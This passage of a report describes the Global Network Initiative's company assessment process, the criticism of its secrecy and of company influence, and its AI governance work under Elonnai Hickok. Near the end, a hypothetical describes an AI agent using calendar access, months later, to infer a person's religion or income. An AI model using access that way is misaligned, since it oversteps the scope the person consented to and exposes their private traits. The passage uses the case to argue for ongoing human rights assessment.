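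2. The assessor works through a long questionnaire on the company's policies, using internal documents and interviews with staff. The company may draft most of the answers itself, in which case the assessor verifies them.
3. The company and the assessor agree on case studies, usually eight. Four should be about government demands, split between free expression and privacy, and at least two about how the company looks for risks. GNI's non-company members suggest cases, and the assessor must list any that were turned down, with the reason.
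4. The company reads the draft report twice. It can correct errors and take out confidential material. A law firm then checks the report for antitrust problems.
5. A task force drawn from GNI's Accountability Committee reads the report and questions the company and the assessor. It makes an initial decision on whether the company is making a "good faith effort" to implement the principles "with improvement over time".
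6. The board makes the final decision. If the company fails, the board can order corrective steps, place it under special review and eventually expel it.
7. GNI publishes the decision in its annual report. The company has six months after that to tell the public about the outcome, in whatever format it likes.

The evidence gets thinner at each stage:

| Who | What they see |
| --- | --- |
| The assessor | Internal documents and interviews, except for anything the company withholds |
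| The task force and the board | The assessor's report, without the confidential material that the company removed |
| The public | The board's decision and general lessons, with most cases anonymised |

A company can withhold information for legal or competitive reasons, among others. The assessor must then state in the report whether it saw enough information to carry out the assessment.

Until the current, fifth assessment cycle, only board members reviewed the reports. Aung (2025), in *Enhancing Participation and Improving the Mechanics of Assessment*, explained that GNI's membership had outgrown its board, so the board opened the reviews to the whole Accountability Committee. Any GNI member can join the committee after accepting its rules on training, participation and confidentiality. A wider range of people can now question companies, although the board can still overrule the committee.

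GNI completed six assessments in 2025: Google, Meta, Verizon, the South African phone company MTN, Zoom and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. In January 2025 Aung had expected GNI to assess every company due in the cycle by the end of that year, but the assessments of Microsoft, Nokia and others were delayed into 2026.

The published findings are mostly about how companies organise themselves. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Insights from the 2025 GNI Public Assessment Report* (2026), Zoom should set up a human rights team under a senior manager, MTN should simplify its human rights handbook for non-expert regional staff, and Wikimedia should write down a standard procedure for government demands. The advice is sensible, but the public cannot use it to judge whether a company gave in too easily to a particular government.

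### Secrecy and company influence

The best-known objection to GNI came from a founding member, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group. EFF resigned in October 2013, a few months after Edward Snowden leaked details of mass surveillance by the US government. It said it could no longer sign joint statements with companies that were legally barred from telling it what the government had made them do. It also doubted that even an independent audit could uncover secret surveillance.

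GNI has never really solved this problem, and perhaps no voluntary body could. GNI acknowledges in its rules that the law may stop a company from showing the assessor relevant information. The assessor can tell the board that information is missing but can't find out what it is.

A second concern is the companies' influence over their own assessments. The company under review picks its assessor, has a say in which cases the assessor studies, may write the first draft of the report, and edits the report before GNI sees it. In the first four cycles, the board found that every company it assessed was making a good faith effort. That could be because only willing companies join, but the standard is also lenient, since a company can make mistakes and still meet it.

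GNI replies that confidentiality makes the assessments better. Companies share sensitive cases because they know GNI won't publish them, and people from civil society can then ask detailed questions about them. GNI also acknowledges that its board can't check each of the thousands of requests a large company receives every year.

The argument is strong where lives are at stake. If a phone company quietly resists a military government, publishing the details could endanger its local employees. The argument is much weaker as a defence of letting companies choose their own assessors, because GNI could assign assessors from the same accredited list without revealing anything confidential.

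In the Global Network Initiative's *Interview with GNI Managing Director Elonnai Hickok* (2025), Hickok said that GNI had begun to organise consultations between companies and human rights groups, partly as a new source of revenue. For example, it helped a company deal with the situation in Myanmar. She was proud of this work, and it may well lead to better decisions. But critics might also question this arrangement, because GNI has a reason to keep companies happy if it earns money from them and also assesses them.

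### Hickok's views on AI

The same interview appears to be her fullest public statement on AI since she joined GNI. GNI posted it in December 2025 but first printed it in its annual report for 2024, so her remarks are about that year.

Hickok said that rules for technology still lack evidence and expertise from the "Global Majority" (Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East). She thought GNI could help by bringing local priorities into international discussions. She also noted that some governments in these regions were deliberately departing from European and North American regulation. More local evidence may therefore not lead to common rules, but she hoped international human rights standards would keep national laws coherent.

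On AI, she saw governments shifting towards "securitization and sovereignty", meaning that they increasingly treat AI as a matter of national security and want control over it within their own borders. She gave no examples, but export controls on chips and government spending on national AI models are clear ones.

Her most distinctive point was that people who discuss AI and human rights pay too little attention to the pressure governments put on AI companies. A ministry could, for instance, order a chatbot's developer to block answers about a massacre or hand over a dissident's conversations. GNI's principles were written for this kind of pressure, but her AI research at CIS had mostly been about governments as buyers and regulators of AI.

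She also mentioned informal pressure on companies, which is harder to document because there may be no written order.

### GNI's work on AI

GNI started documenting such cases in 2024, and its website now has a section called "Government Interventions in AI". Hickok said she was excited about the work, but it is unclear whether she wrote any of it.

GNI has also added AI to its company assessments. Aung (2024) said in *Adapting GNI's Assessment Process to Meet Evolving Expectations* that assessors would use the case studies to examine how companies check their AI products for human rights risks. In the 2025 round, GNI reported that Zoom carries out privacy impact assessments for its AI features.

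GNI's largest AI project is Multistakeholder Approaches to Participation in AI Governance (MAP-AI), which it launched in 2025 with the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi. The project tries to get people from under-represented countries and groups into the meetings where governments and companies discuss AI rules. In July 2026, according to GNI's *News* page, MAP-AI participants followed the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and GNI published policy ideas based on their discussions. GNI does not credit Hickok with starting or running the project, though its aim fits her concern about missing expertise and the partner is Indian. The staff list names Grant Baker, formerly of Freedom House, as the project's consultant.

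On 17 and 18 November 2026, GNI held an online forum to connect people who work on AI safety with people who work on AI and human rights. GNI had found that the two groups seldom talk to each other, according to its *Event Resources* (2026). AI safety researchers tend to study whether a model behaves as its developers intend, while human rights specialists start with the people it may harm.

In the talks, Nancy Adossi of the Masakhane Hub, which works on African languages, asked whose languages and voices shape a model before safety training begins. Alyssa Ofstein of Microsoft spoke about human rights controls for AI systems, and Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution spoke about independent testing. GNI did not name Hickok as a speaker or moderator, but it did not list the panellists.

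GNI also held a call for members on how to assess AI agents, which can take actions and use other software on a person's behalf. Yang (2026) reported in *Evolving Human Rights Due Diligence and Impact Assessments* that Marlena Wisniak of ECNL argued a single assessment is not enough for an agent. An agent with permission to read someone's calendar might, months later, combine it with other data to work out the person's religion or income, which the person probably never imagined when giving permission.

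Wisniak therefore wanted companies to keep reassessing an agent for as long as people use it, and to give the most scrutiny to policing and immigration enforcement, where the people affected are least able to object. In 2018 Hickok and her CIS colleagues had also asked for assessments before the state used AI and for continuing evaluation afterwards. Hilary Ross, who leads GNI's learning programme, organised the call, and Grace Yang, a research fellow, wrote it up.
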